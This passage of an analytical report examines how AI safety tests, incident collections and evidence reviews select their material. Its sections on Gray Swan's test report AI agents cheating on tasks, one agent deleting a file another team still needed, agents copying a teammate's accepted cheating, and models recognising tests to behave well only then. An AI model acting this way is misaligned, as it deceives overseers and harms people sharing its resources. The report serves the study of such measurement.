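Filtering with more models helps only the comparison between those models. In the next example, model A fails on 10% of the pool, B on 20% and C on 30%, and their failures are again independent.

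| Prompts kept | Number | A fails | B fails | C fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Those that beat A | 100 | 100% | 20% | 30% |
| Those that beat A or B | 280 | 36% | 71% | 30% |
| Those that beat A, B or C | 496 | 20% | 40% | 60% |

When A and B are used as filters, they are ranked correctly relative to each other, but C, the least safe of the three, is ranked safest. The ranking is correct when all three models are used as filters. Adding a fourth model to the comparison would make it wrong again, so a test set filtered this way tends to make new releases look safer than they are.

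Real models' failures are rarely independent. A model that shares training data or methods with A will probably fail on many of the same prompts. Selecting prompts that A failed therefore puts similar models at a disadvantage too, and favours models from unrelated developers.

Chance also affects the results, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose that A has a 20% chance of failing each time it is given any prompt. If it were tested again on the 200 prompts it failed, it would fail only about 40 of them, and its failure rate would fall from 100% to 20% without any change to the model. A developer who tests a new model on the prompts an old model failed should therefore expect a lower failure rate even if the new model is no safer.

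Gray Swan uses its contests to find attacks for its tests. If it keeps mainly attacks that worked, the tests would put models that were in the contests at a disadvantage compared with models that were not. The disadvantage would shrink or disappear if developers had since fixed the weaknesses that the contestants found.

Designers can keep the difficult prompts and still recover the original failure rate. In the first example, they could keep the 200 prompts that A failed and a random 80 of the 800 it passed, and count each of the 80 ten times. B would fail about 40 of the first group and 16 of the second, so its estimated failure rate would be (40 + 16 × 10) / 1,000, or 20%. This works only if the designers record how many prompts they discarded and choose the easy ones at random. A simpler precaution is to leave the filtering model out of the ranking.

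### What 1,331 incidents suggest about tests

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* starts from reported harms and examines whether ordinary safety tests would have anticipated them. Of its 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. To qualify, an incident had to involve AI materially, affect at least one person under 18, and be described in enough detail to classify both the harm and the failure behind it. The researchers excluded duplicates, speculation without an actual event, and cases in which a child's involvement was implausible.

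After a pilot, two team members independently coded the incidents and then settled their disagreements. They assigned each incident one main failure, the one most directly involved in the harm.

| Where the main failure lay | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, governance and product design | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% |

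The study concludes that tests of a model alone cannot anticipate the harms most often documented for children. One example is a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. A test that judges one reply at a time could miss such a case, because each message might follow the rules. In another example, a school's detection system mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The error was ordinary, and the harm came largely from a procedure that sent police without a person first confirming the alarm.

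However, the researchers did not run any benchmark on these cases. They inferred what benchmarks would miss from where the failures lay. In 85% of the incidents, the failure lay outside the model's behaviour, but that is not the share that tests would miss. For example, the researchers file Snapchat's chatbot under deployment because it discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, although a test set could include prompts from users who say they are 13. Testers can also check whether an image generator refuses abusive requests, which would cover some of the misuse. The school's false alarm, on the other hand, counts as a failure of the model, but a test of the detector could not have revealed what the police would do.

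The coding is also uncertain. In a random sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement on the failure was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. By convention, values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. But the coders disagreed most over distinctions within the table's broad groups, such as improper versus malicious use. These disagreements don't change the group totals, so the totals are probably more reliable than the detailed labels.

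Reporting bias could change the shares considerably. A chatbot's bad answer to a child will seldom make the news, but a lawsuit over missing age checks may well. If model failures were a quarter as likely as other incidents to enter the collection, their true share would be 41% instead of 15%. If they were about a sixth as likely, it would be half. But slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot are also underreported, and tests of single replies are bad at finding them. The bias could therefore make the study's case look either stronger or weaker than it is.

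Despite reporting bias, the reported cases show that some children have come to harm in ways that a test of isolated replies would not detect. These cases give designers a reason to add long conversations, stated ages and unsafe settings to their tests, but do not show what proportion of the tests each should make up.

### Gray Swan's 25 scenarios

Scenarios for AI agents take more work to write than prompts, so test sets built from them tend to be small. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, has 25 scenarios and covers 20 models. Gray Swan defines a model's rate as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal describes these as shares of scenarios,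 but that does not match Gray Swan's definition, and 62.8% of 25 is not a whole number.

Gray Swan's researchers write the scenarios, which are set in 11 environments, and run each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent failed by deleting a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan counts this as cheating because its definition includes reaching a goal by crossing a boundary. Under a narrower definition that covered only attempts to fool the scoring, the deletion would count as a destructive mistake.

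Each of the 25 scenarios counts for 4% of the result. Astra's 0.8% is what an agent would score if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. If Gray Swan replaced a scenario in which Astra never cheats with one in which it always does, Astra's rate would rise to 4.8%, above the 4.1% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The order of the best models could therefore easily change. Gray Swan's range for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

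The gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is much more robust. To close it, Astra would have to cheat every time in at least 16 new scenarios, if Gemini's score stayed the same. But the ranking may not hold on other tests. Google's newest models trail the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on reward hacking, but they were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions in material that an agent reads.

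Small changes to a scenario can also matter more than the choice of model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on teams of agents with six frontier models. When the shared record of the team's work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated. A test set with only single-agent tasks would miss this effect, but including a cheating teammate in every task would make most models look dishonest.

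The number of runs in a test also affects yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a model cheats. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating by all five models it tested on hacking tasks. Almost any model will cheat at least once if the test has enough runs. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs has a 98% chance of cheating at least once in 500.

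To estimate how often an agent cheats in real work, one would also need to know how often it has the opportunity:

cheating per task = share of tasks with an opportunity × cheating rate when there is one

If 3% of tasks included a temptation to cheat like those in the tests, an agent that gave in 62.8% of the time would cheat on about 1.9% of tasks. If 30% did, it would cheat on about 19%. Gray Swan's rates measure only how often agents give in, and only to the temptations its researchers thought of. Recorded sessions like Zhang's could show how often temptations arise, if someone counted those that agents resisted as well as those they gave in to.

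Gray Swan publishes its methodology, a log of changes, and results for each model and environment. Outsiders can use these to check whether the ranking changes when any one environment is left out, but they can't judge whether a particular scenario was fair because the company keeps the test items private. Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. That gives the company a reason to please developers, which makes the private scenarios harder to trust.

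### Publishing a test without spoiling it

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of models' training data. A model that has seen a test in training may behave well on it without being safer elsewhere, a problem known as *contamination*. This can happen by accident, because developers collect much of their training data from the web. But keeping items private also makes it harder for outsiders to find flawed ones, such as a task that no agent could complete honestly.

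*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), another test of reward hacking, plants detectable ways to cheat in ordinary computing tasks, so software can detect their use without relying on another model's judgment. Efroni released all the tasks and the complete records of what the agents did. Anyone can therefore check whether a planted shortcut was really cheating, but future models may learn to avoid these particular shortcuts. The automatic check would also miss any form of cheating that wasn't planted.

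Records of past runs are useful even when the test later proves faulty. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of SWE-bench, a coding test in which agents could exploit a project's version history. The test's website had kept records of the agents' work, so outsiders could assess how much the loophole had affected the ranking. NIST suggests that evaluators who want to keep a test usable could share data on a representative subset of tasks and hold back the rest.

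The prompts that designers publish have to be a random sample of the test set, or at least be chosen by a published rule. If designers publish their best prompts, readers will overestimate the quality of the rest. A random sample can also reveal contamination. Suppose designers publish 100 of 1,000 prompts, and models at first fail on about 20% of both the published and the hidden prompts. If a new model later fails on 5% of the published prompts and 18% of the hidden ones, it has probably learned the published ones. A gap of two or three points could be chance, because the margin of error with 100 prompts is several points.

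Designers can also publish the sampling rule and keep the sample private. TRACE's rule would be easy to state without revealing its 1,993 prompts. But the pool it samples from, S-Eval and WildChat, is public, so a developer could train a guardrail on the whole pool and do well on any sample from it. To prevent this, the pool has to be private too, and outsiders then need other evidence of what it contains.

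An independent evaluator could inspect how a company chooses its prompts and scenarios. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. The company says it cannot publish all of its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. METR will publish its conclusions instead. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that evaluators with such access publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

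These arrangements cover a developer's risks in general, and neither announcement describes an inspection of how tests are selected. But an evaluator with enough access could read the prompts that the designers discarded, draw its own sample from the private pool and compare the results. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, and this condition would matter just as much for someone inspecting a private test set.

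## How reviews of AI risk select their evidence

There are several ways to choose studies for an evidence review. A *systematic review*, as in medicine, follows rules set in advance. In an *expert synthesis*, a panel of specialists judges which evidence matters. In a *community-built list*, the compilers publish a first version and ask readers what is missing.

### How the MIT AI Risk Repository found its frameworks

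A systematic review works best for a narrow question with a large literature, because other people can check the search. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to collect published frameworks that classify the risks of AI. They registered a protocol in April 2024, then searched the academic database Scopus and seven preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review. They looked in titles, abstracts and keywords for a term for AI, a word such as "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". This search would have missed a paper that used only "threats" or "dangers" in those fields.

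The search, citations and experts' suggestions produced 17,288 records. Two people screened the search results using software that learns from screening decisions and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They stopped once several conditions were met, including a run of 50 irrelevant records, leaving 9,343 records unscreened. This saved a great deal of work, but it could also miss relevant papers. One of four key papers that the team already knew about was several thousand places down the queue. When the team switched to a different model, that paper appeared within the first two records. The switch may also have moved up relevant papers that the team didn't know about, but the team had no way to check for those.

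Slattery and colleagues read 91 documents in full and included 43. Their rules excluded documents that were not in English and those about a single country or industry. They disclose that, after registration, they also excluded documents that covered only one category of risk and those about the sources of risk or how to assess it. They later added 31 recommended documents, for a total of 74. They accepted 22 of the first 44 recommendations but only nine of the next 78. Perhaps few suitable frameworks remained to be found, or the recommendations became less relevant.

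### What a count of named risks can show

The repository's 1,725 entries make a good checklist. On average, a framework covers eight of the 24 types of risk in the repository's classification, so a company that relies on one framework will probably overlook risks that others have named.

The number of entries for a risk is a poor guide to its importance. The repository does not record how likely or severe a risk is. Because each category and subcategory gets its own entry, a framework that divides privacy into ten parts adds many more entries than one that treats it as a whole. The 74 documents also include several related versions of one influential classification of language-model risks, so the same idea can count more than once.

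Of the frameworks that Slattery and colleagues reviewed, only 7% mention risks from interactions between AI agents, and only 3% mention the welfare of AI systems. The reviewers suggest that future frameworks may need to cover such subjects better. They excluded any paper devoted entirely to one of these subjects, so the low percentages show only that general frameworks rarely mention them. Researchers may still be studying them intensively elsewhere.

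The team also suggests that regulators could use training requirements for risks attributed to human decisions (38% of those classified by cause) and technical standards for risks attributed to AI systems (42%). This is a reasonable way to match measures to causes, but the percentages are shares of entries, not of harm, so they should not determine how a regulator divides its budget.

### How the International AI Safety Report chose its evidence

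A systematic search is less useful for a question such as whether people could lose control of future AI systems, because much of the evidence is theory, forecasts and laboratory experiments. Experts can weigh these kinds of evidence together, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) do for general-purpose AI in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

The writing team had more than 30 members and full discretion over the content. An advisory panel nominated by the countries and organisations that back the report gave technical feedback. In its account of the process, the team says who wrote and reviewed the text but gives no search terms or inclusion rules. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the writers rejected a missing study or never saw it.

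After a consultation, Bengio and colleagues limited this edition to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the new one leaves such broader concerns to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel. Their absence is therefore not evidence that these risks have shrunk. The writers used only evidence published before December 2025, which excludes events such as the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026. They acknowledge that the evidence is uneven. It is robust for harms from AI-generated media, for example, but for risks from future capabilities it depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

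Outside experts reviewed early drafts. The advisory panel then reviewed a combined draft, as did a group of senior researchers, 30 civil society organisations and 18 industry organisations. Such reviewers can point out errors and missing studies, and companies know things about their own models that nobody else does. But the companies also have an interest in the result, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were reviewing a text about the risks of their own products. The writers decided which comments to accept, and the published report names the reviewers but does not print their comments. The review was not entirely external, because five of the civil society organisations, including SaferAI and the Alan Turing Institute, had affiliates on the writing team.

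Readers can partly check the industry's influence on the evidence because the reference list has an asterisk beside any paper that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. Of the first 100 references, 45 have an asterisk. Most of these 45 describe particular AI systems, for which company documents are the natural source, so the share may be lower in the chapters on risk.

The asterisks also undercount industry papers. For example, the 2022 paper on how OpenAI used human feedback to train models to follow instructions has no asterisk, but Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) describe its authors as exclusively from OpenAI in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*.

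### SafetyPrompts and the case against keyword search

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) catalogue open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models. They call their work a systematic review, but they relied largely on other researchers to help build it. In January 2024 they listed 44 datasets they already knew of on a website. They advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, and readers suggested 51 more. They then followed the references in the papers behind these 95 datasets, did the same for each new dataset they found, and added another 49, for a total of 144.

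Röttger and colleagues prefer this approach to keyword search because a keyword search returns thousands of results and still misses relevant datasets whose papers never mention "safety", such as collections of toxic conversations. The approach also produced a useful list long before the paper was finished.

The MIT team's figures allow a rough test of both claims. Of its first 43 documents, 21 came from the keyword search, 13 from citations and nine from experts. Keyword search alone would have missed about half of them, but it was no less efficient than the other routes. If the 7,945 records the team screened included all 4,192 from citations and experts, as its method describes, about 3,750 came from the keyword search. The search then yielded one qualifying document for about every 180 records, and citations and experts together yielded one for about every 190.

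A large number of results is therefore a weak reason to avoid keyword search, at least when software can rank them. But keyword search can miss documents, which is a strong reason not to rely on it alone. Combining it with another method, as the MIT team did, is probably best, although datasets may be harder to find by keyword than risk frameworks.

The method SafetyPrompts used to find datasets also has gaps. A paper can cite only earlier or concurrent work, so SafetyPrompts had to rely for the newest datasets mainly on readers on Twitter and Reddit, both of which China blocks. Of the 144 datasets, 113 (78%) are only in English and ten only in Chinese. English probably does dominate, but Chinese researchers had less chance to suggest missing datasets.

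The list also includes only datasets that anyone can download. Teams made up entirely of industry researchers published 30 of them (21%). Companies keep many of their tests private, as Gray Swan does, so the 21% doesn't measure companies' share of all safety tests.

### A reporting standard is not the same as an open record

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews 373 studies of whether tests of language models measure what they are supposed to. It follows the PRISMA 2020 checklist and reports how many records remained at each stage. Ulurmak and Kurban found 2,734 records, removed 527 duplicates and screened the other 2,207. They then assessed 389 studies in detail and excluded 16 of them.

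However, the researchers offer the protocol, search record and screening documents only on "reasonable request". This is inconsistent with the paper's statement that the exact queries, the exclusion table and the screening decisions are in a supplement. A reader who has to ask for a record can get it only if the researchers are willing to reply and still have the files years later.

Outsiders would need these records to interpret the totals. In July 2026, Ulurmak and Kurban added searches of Scopus and Web of Science that returned 2,497 records. If the total of 2,734 includes these, the other sources, including Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar, contributed only 237. They may have filtered the results from those other sources before counting them, but readers cannot tell from the totals alone.

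Ulurmak and Kurban eliminated 1,818 records by screening titles and abstracts, over 100 times as many as they eliminated by assessing studies in detail. They leave independent duplicate screening to future updates, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have disagreed.

Röttger and colleagues used a less formal method, but two team members reviewed every candidate dataset. They also published their spreadsheet, their code and a list of excluded datasets with reasons, so readers can look up why a particular dataset is missing, which a flow diagram would not allow.

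### Evidence that never reaches a reviewer

Even a perfect search finds only what someone has studied and published. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the evidence on AI is biased from the start, partly because companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023. Microsoft worked on a fix but never published a report on the cause.

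*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much detail developers and third parties report about seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the team included developers' reports whether or not they mentioned these subjects, but searched for third-party studies that evaluated them. Such studies could hardly score zero.

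The trend among developers is better evidence. Their average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 to 0.18 between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025. The 2022 figure covers only four models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they compared successive models from the same developer. One person at a company told them that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies did not report on it.

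Strauss and colleagues analysed 9,439 papers on generative AI from five large companies and six American universities. After dividing the credit for joint papers, they found that the companies produced 30% of the papers but received 60% of the citations. Reviewers who find studies by following references will therefore encounter company research more often than its share of papers would suggest.

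Strauss and colleagues counted only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' as dealing with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They blame commercial incentives and an interest in existential risk that directs attention to models rather than to products in use. The true shares are probably higher, because the team searched titles and abstracts for a short list of keywords. The search would miss a paper about emotional dependence on a companion chatbot if its title and abstract lacked words such as "addictive" and "persuasive".

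Researchers who look for a danger and don't find it may not publish. According to *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, journals often reject negative results, other researchers seldom cite them, and funders prefer positive ones. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, estimates the resulting distortion in drug discovery, psychology and cancer biology, but not in AI safety.

Publication bias could lead a review to overstate how often tests find deception. Suppose 20 teams test whether models deceive their users in a certain situation, and four find that they do. If three of those four teams publish, but only four of the other 16 do, then three of the seven published studies (43%) report deception, although only 20% of all the teams found it.

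Companies that test their own products have the opposite incentive, because a failed test is embarrassing. Academic papers may therefore exaggerate a danger that company reports understate. A review that combines both may still be inaccurate, because nobody knows how large either error is.

Reviewers must also decide whether to include preprints. Of the MIT repository's 74 documents, 26 are preprints, 25 are peer-reviewed articles, and the rest are conference papers and reports. Admitting only peer-reviewed articles would have excluded two-thirds of the documents. Including preprints keeps a review up to date, but readers depend on the reviewers to find mistakes that a journal's referees might have caught.

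### Should regulators wait for better evidence?

Casper and colleagues conclude that regulators who insist on strong evidence will neglect risks that are hard to study. They distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. Weak evidence can justify delaying a ban on some use of AI, but it is also a reason to require risk assessments and incident reports now, because these would produce better evidence.

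Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the campaigns that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. They criticize a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. They found that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article did not disclose. This is a fair complaint about disclosure, but it does not show that the article's argument is wrong.

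*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarises public comments that reject the comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels. According to these comments, AI companies are more cooperative, since they publish safety reports, release open-weight models and invite people to attack their systems. AI companies probably do disclose more than tobacco companies did, but a company that discloses voluntarily can leave out whatever looks bad. It can also stop disclosing, as the decline that Reuel and colleagues found shows.

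Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues accept that it might, but only if the evidence persuades policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. They answer the objection that process rules would be burdensome by pointing out that leading developers have already promised to take some of the most demanding steps.

All 17 people who wrote the criticised article, with three others, also wrote *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025). They still want evidence to guide policy, and warn that this is "far from inevitable". The two sides also work together. Casper and Bommasani are both in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Casper helped to write the paper on the MIT repository. Reviews benefit from including people who disagree, but reviews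 that share contributors, like databases that share sources, do not independently confirm each other.

### One question, two bodies of evidence

Ulurmak and Kurban examine whether tests before release can be trusted to show if a model is dangerous. They base their main synthesis on research papers and keep company reports separate. They conclude that test scores are useful but easy to overinterpret. In one study they cite, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had become poor at separating the best models. In another, which covered 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They also mention a report by the evaluator METR on models that exploited flaws in their tests, but only as examples, which cannot show how common the problem is.

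Bengio and colleagues draw on both papers and company documents. They conclude that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

If scores are merely imprecise, developers can write new prompts and use better statistics. If a model can recognise a test, it might behave well only during the test, so developers would also need to monitor its behaviour after release.

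The choice of sources may not explain the whole difference. Ulurmak and Kurban also include preprints, and they accept evidence from about six months later than Bengio and colleagues do. A stricter comparison would repeat the same review and change only the rule on sources.

The MIT repository's data are public, so anyone could test how leaving out preprints and reports would change its results. Removing the 26 preprints and 15 reports would leave 33 of the 74 documents. About five of the 74 mention risks from interactions between AI agents. If all five were preprints or reports, that share would fall from 7% to zero, although the risk would be the same.

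## What an auditor must be able to check, and what that costs

A collection is *auditable* if its compilers document it well enough for outsiders to check the inclusion decisions and test how those decisions affect the conclusions. The MIT repository's public data meet part of this standard.

Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 people who work on AI risk, and 42 said they would use other people's estimates of incident trends if they could trust them. According to the team's summary, trust would require a transparent and reproducible method, clearly defined inclusion criteria, explicit acknowledgement of reporting bias and gaps, and consistency over time.

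This is weak evidence of demand. The team had already consulted 29 of the 44 about the project, few people would refuse to use results they trusted, and the paper does not report how many respondents named each condition. However, 35 also said they would have time to apply the method themselves, at one to two hours per question. They would need the underlying records as well as the totals to do that.

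### Four levels of auditability

1. *Published criteria.* Outsiders can read the rules for what enters the collection.
2. *Recorded decisions.* Outsiders can see why the compilers admitted or rejected each candidate.
3. *Open rejections.* The compilers keep the rejected candidates, and outsiders can inspect them.
4. *Repeatable selection.* Another team can repeat the whole selection and compare its results with the original.

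The Aviation Safety Network, which keeps a public database of aircraft accidents and incidents, publishes good inclusion criteria. It lists the incidents it includes, such as cockpit fires and landings on a closed runway, and gives examples of what it leaves out, such as bomb threats, stowaways and false smoke warnings. Some rules are easy to apply, like the one that includes any damage grounding an aircraft for at least two days. Others require judgement, like the one for flights that "only marginally avoided" hitting the ground, and an auditor can't tell from the published criteria how an editor judged a particular flight.

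An auditor can check a recorded reason. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), a record in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), includes a passage on why the monitor labelled the event an incident or hazard, so a reader who disagrees can see which step to dispute. But a language model probably wrote the passage, and a model's explanation may not match what produced the label.

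Recorded reasons also help an auditor distinguish a mistake from a hard case. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* argues that some uncertainty about causes, harm and technical details is unavoidable. Two careful editors may therefore disagree about an event, and a note of what the first editor was unsure about will keep the second from treating the disagreement as an error.

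Auditors need the rejected candidates as well as the reasons for admitting events, because those reasons can't show whether the compilers wrongly rejected other events. Röttger and colleagues published their rejected candidates for SafetyPrompts, but incident databases rarely seem to do this. The AI Incident Database (AIID) website links to a queue of submissions, but the guide by Atherton and McGregor describes no public log of rejected submissions.

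Hamilton and colleagues tested the most demanding level when they repeated parts of ten medical reviews. The purpose is to find out whether disagreements between the first and second teams would change a conclusion, so the teams need not agree about every case.

### The minimum record

An auditor needs nine items:

- *Target population:* which cases the records are meant to represent, including unrecorded ones.
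- *Sources and searches:* the outlets, archives and languages, with the exact search terms and dates.
- *Versioned criteria:* every version of the rules, with its date, and a mark on each record for the version that applied.
- *Counting unit:* what one record stands for, and how editors treat campaigns and repeated failures.
- *Screeners:* who made the decisions, or which exact model made them and with what instructions.
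- *Exclusions:* each rejected candidate, with the reason.
- *Merge log:* which records the editors combined, when and why.
- *Frozen snapshots:* dated copies that nobody changes afterwards.
- *Funding interests:* who pays for the collection, what they sell, and what influence they get in return.

The merge log matters because merging entries can change a ranking. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* reports that in May 2024 the AIID linked 39 incidents to Tesla as deployer and 36 to Facebook. If editors had found a second Facebook entry with four other incidents and merged the two, Facebook would have overtaken Tesla without any new incident. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers about this effect and ask them to record the date of the data they use.

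Some of these items are already standard for machine-learning data. *Datasheets for Datasets*, published in final form by Timnit Gebru and colleagues in 2021, lists questions for dataset creators to answer, including who funded the work, whether the data are a sample, how they drew it, and whether older versions will remain available. However, a datasheet describes a dataset as a whole. An answer such as "We removed irrelevant events" may be true, but an auditor can't check it without seeing the removed events.

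Reporting standards for AI evaluations have a similar limit. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reports on chemical and biological tests of AI models, covers such things as how developers built and scored a test and how people perform on it. These details help readers interpret a score, but to check how the designers selected the prompts, readers would also need the ones that were discarded. A datasheet or an evaluation report could summarize the minimum record, with the logs attached.

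### A database that grades its evidence

Even a small new project can document a good deal. *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (Miessler, November 2026) announced *AI Hacking Incidents*, a website that tracks cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or credibly may have. The site counts each operation as one entry and grades it by the strength of the evidence of AI use.

| Grade | Evidence that attackers used AI | Entries |
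|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator says so and has direct evidence, such as provider records or recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers it from traces, such as code that a model seems to have written | 110 |
| Suspected | It is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

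Readers can choose their own threshold and count 289, 256 or 146 attacks. The strictest threshold counts only confirmed cases, which improves the evidence for each one but probably over-represents attacks that used commercial models. A company that runs a commercial model can confirm an attack from its own records, but no provider sees what attackers do with an open-weight model on their own computers.

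The total for 2024 also depends on the counting unit. Five of the 27 entries come from a joint disclosure by OpenAI and Microsoft that February about state-linked groups that used ChatGPT. Counting them as five operations is reasonable, but counting each announcement once would reduce the total to at most 23.

The site also shows how many independent publishers reported each attack. Of the attacks, 57 had reports from at least two publishers, 201 had reports from only one, and the other 31 are known only through another incident database. If that database was the AIID, its agreement with the site about those 31 doesn't confirm them, because the site got them from the AIID.

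Miessler's newsletter also shows why a collection needs saved, dated copies. On 18 November it gave the total number of attacks as 286, but the site's dataset, dated the day before, has 289 entries. Miessler probably took his figures before the latest update. The difference hardly affects his main finding, that AI carried out some of the attack itself in 45% of the 2026 cases (78 of 174 in the newsletter, 79 of 177 on the site) and in none of the 2024 cases. But the site is meant to be updated daily, so such differences will accumulate. Without a dated copy, a reader who sees the figure of 286 a year from now will not be able to tell which attacks it covered.

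### Four databases compared

The table below compares four databases on the nine items. "Not found" means the item is absent from the database's main public documents, though it may exist elsewhere. For AIAAIC, the comparison relies mostly on *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, which used data from May 2024. For *AI Hacking Incidents*, it covers the home page and Miessler's announcement. "Not examined" marks items that may appear on the site's separate pages about its method, sources and data.

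| Item | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC | AI Hacking Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | Publicly documented incidents | Incidents and hazards worldwide, of which AIM expects to hold a subset | Incidents and controversies relating to AI, algorithms and automation | Cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI |
| Sources and searches | Link and dates for every report; search terms not found | News platform and some AI tags named; full lists not found | Not found | 240 sources, date of last search; list not examined |
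| Versioned criteria | Yes, with a version history | Definitions from May 2024; version history not found | Definition has changed; version history not found | Three grades defined; versions not examined |
| Counting unit | An event or traceable episode | A cluster of news articles | A sudden event that becomes public | One operation |
| Screeners | Two named editors | Three named models; instructions not found | Review before publication; reviewers not found | Not examined |
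| Exclusions | Types of exclusion; log not found | Log not found | Not found | Not examined |
| Merge log | Retired numbers lead to the surviving record | Method described; log not found | Not found | Not examined |
| Frozen snapshots | Weekly copies | No bulk download | A live spreadsheet; frozen copies not found | Dataset dated; old copies not examined |
| Funding interests | Sponsorship terms published | One foundation named | Has premium members; funders not found | Not examined |

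The AIID has the fullest record of the three older databases, largely because of its guide and its weekly copies. AIM has no bulk download, which is a serious obstacle. To study chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues had to download up to 100 results at a time for different dates and join the files. For AIAAIC, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* found that only premium members could see the data on harm, which is what most researchers would want to check.

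No public log of rejected candidates turned up for any of these three. The same paper recommends regular audits of incident databases, but its examples concern records already in them, such as wrongly classified incidents. Atherton and McGregor's priorities for audits concern names, tags, dates and titles. Both kinds of audit would improve the records, but neither would find an incident that an editor had wrongly rejected.

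In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) invited companies in the governance, risk and compliance industry to sponsor the database in return for early access to the data and "direct input into the development of the database". Such companies gain customers if AI incidents look frequent or serious. "Direct input" may refer only to features of the website, and the post does not offer sponsors any say over which incidents enter. Outsiders could check whether sponsors influence those decisions if the AIID published what sponsors asked for and what the editors did in response.

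### How to audit a collection

To check the screening, an auditor judges a random sample of candidates by the published criteria without seeing the original decisions, then compares the two sets of decisions. The sample must be large and include rejected candidates.

AIM's software analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The OECD gives two figures for how many it admits, 10 and 30 a day. At the higher figure, it rejects 970. If an auditor rereads 300 rejected events and finds no mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of finding no mistake in 300 events (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the same limit. An error rate of 1% would mean about 10 missed incidents or hazards a day, against 30 admitted, so AIM could be missing a quarter of what it should have found in its own news feed. At the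 lower figure of 10 admissions a day, it could be missing half.

To bring the possible number of misses down to one a day, the auditor would have to read about 2,900 rejected events without finding a mistake. At a minute each, that takes about 48 hours, compared with five hours for 300. The auditor could learn more in the same time by sampling more of the borderline cases, then adjusting the weights to correct for the extra sampling. In AIM, the borderline cases are probably the events that the smaller model passed and the larger one rejected.

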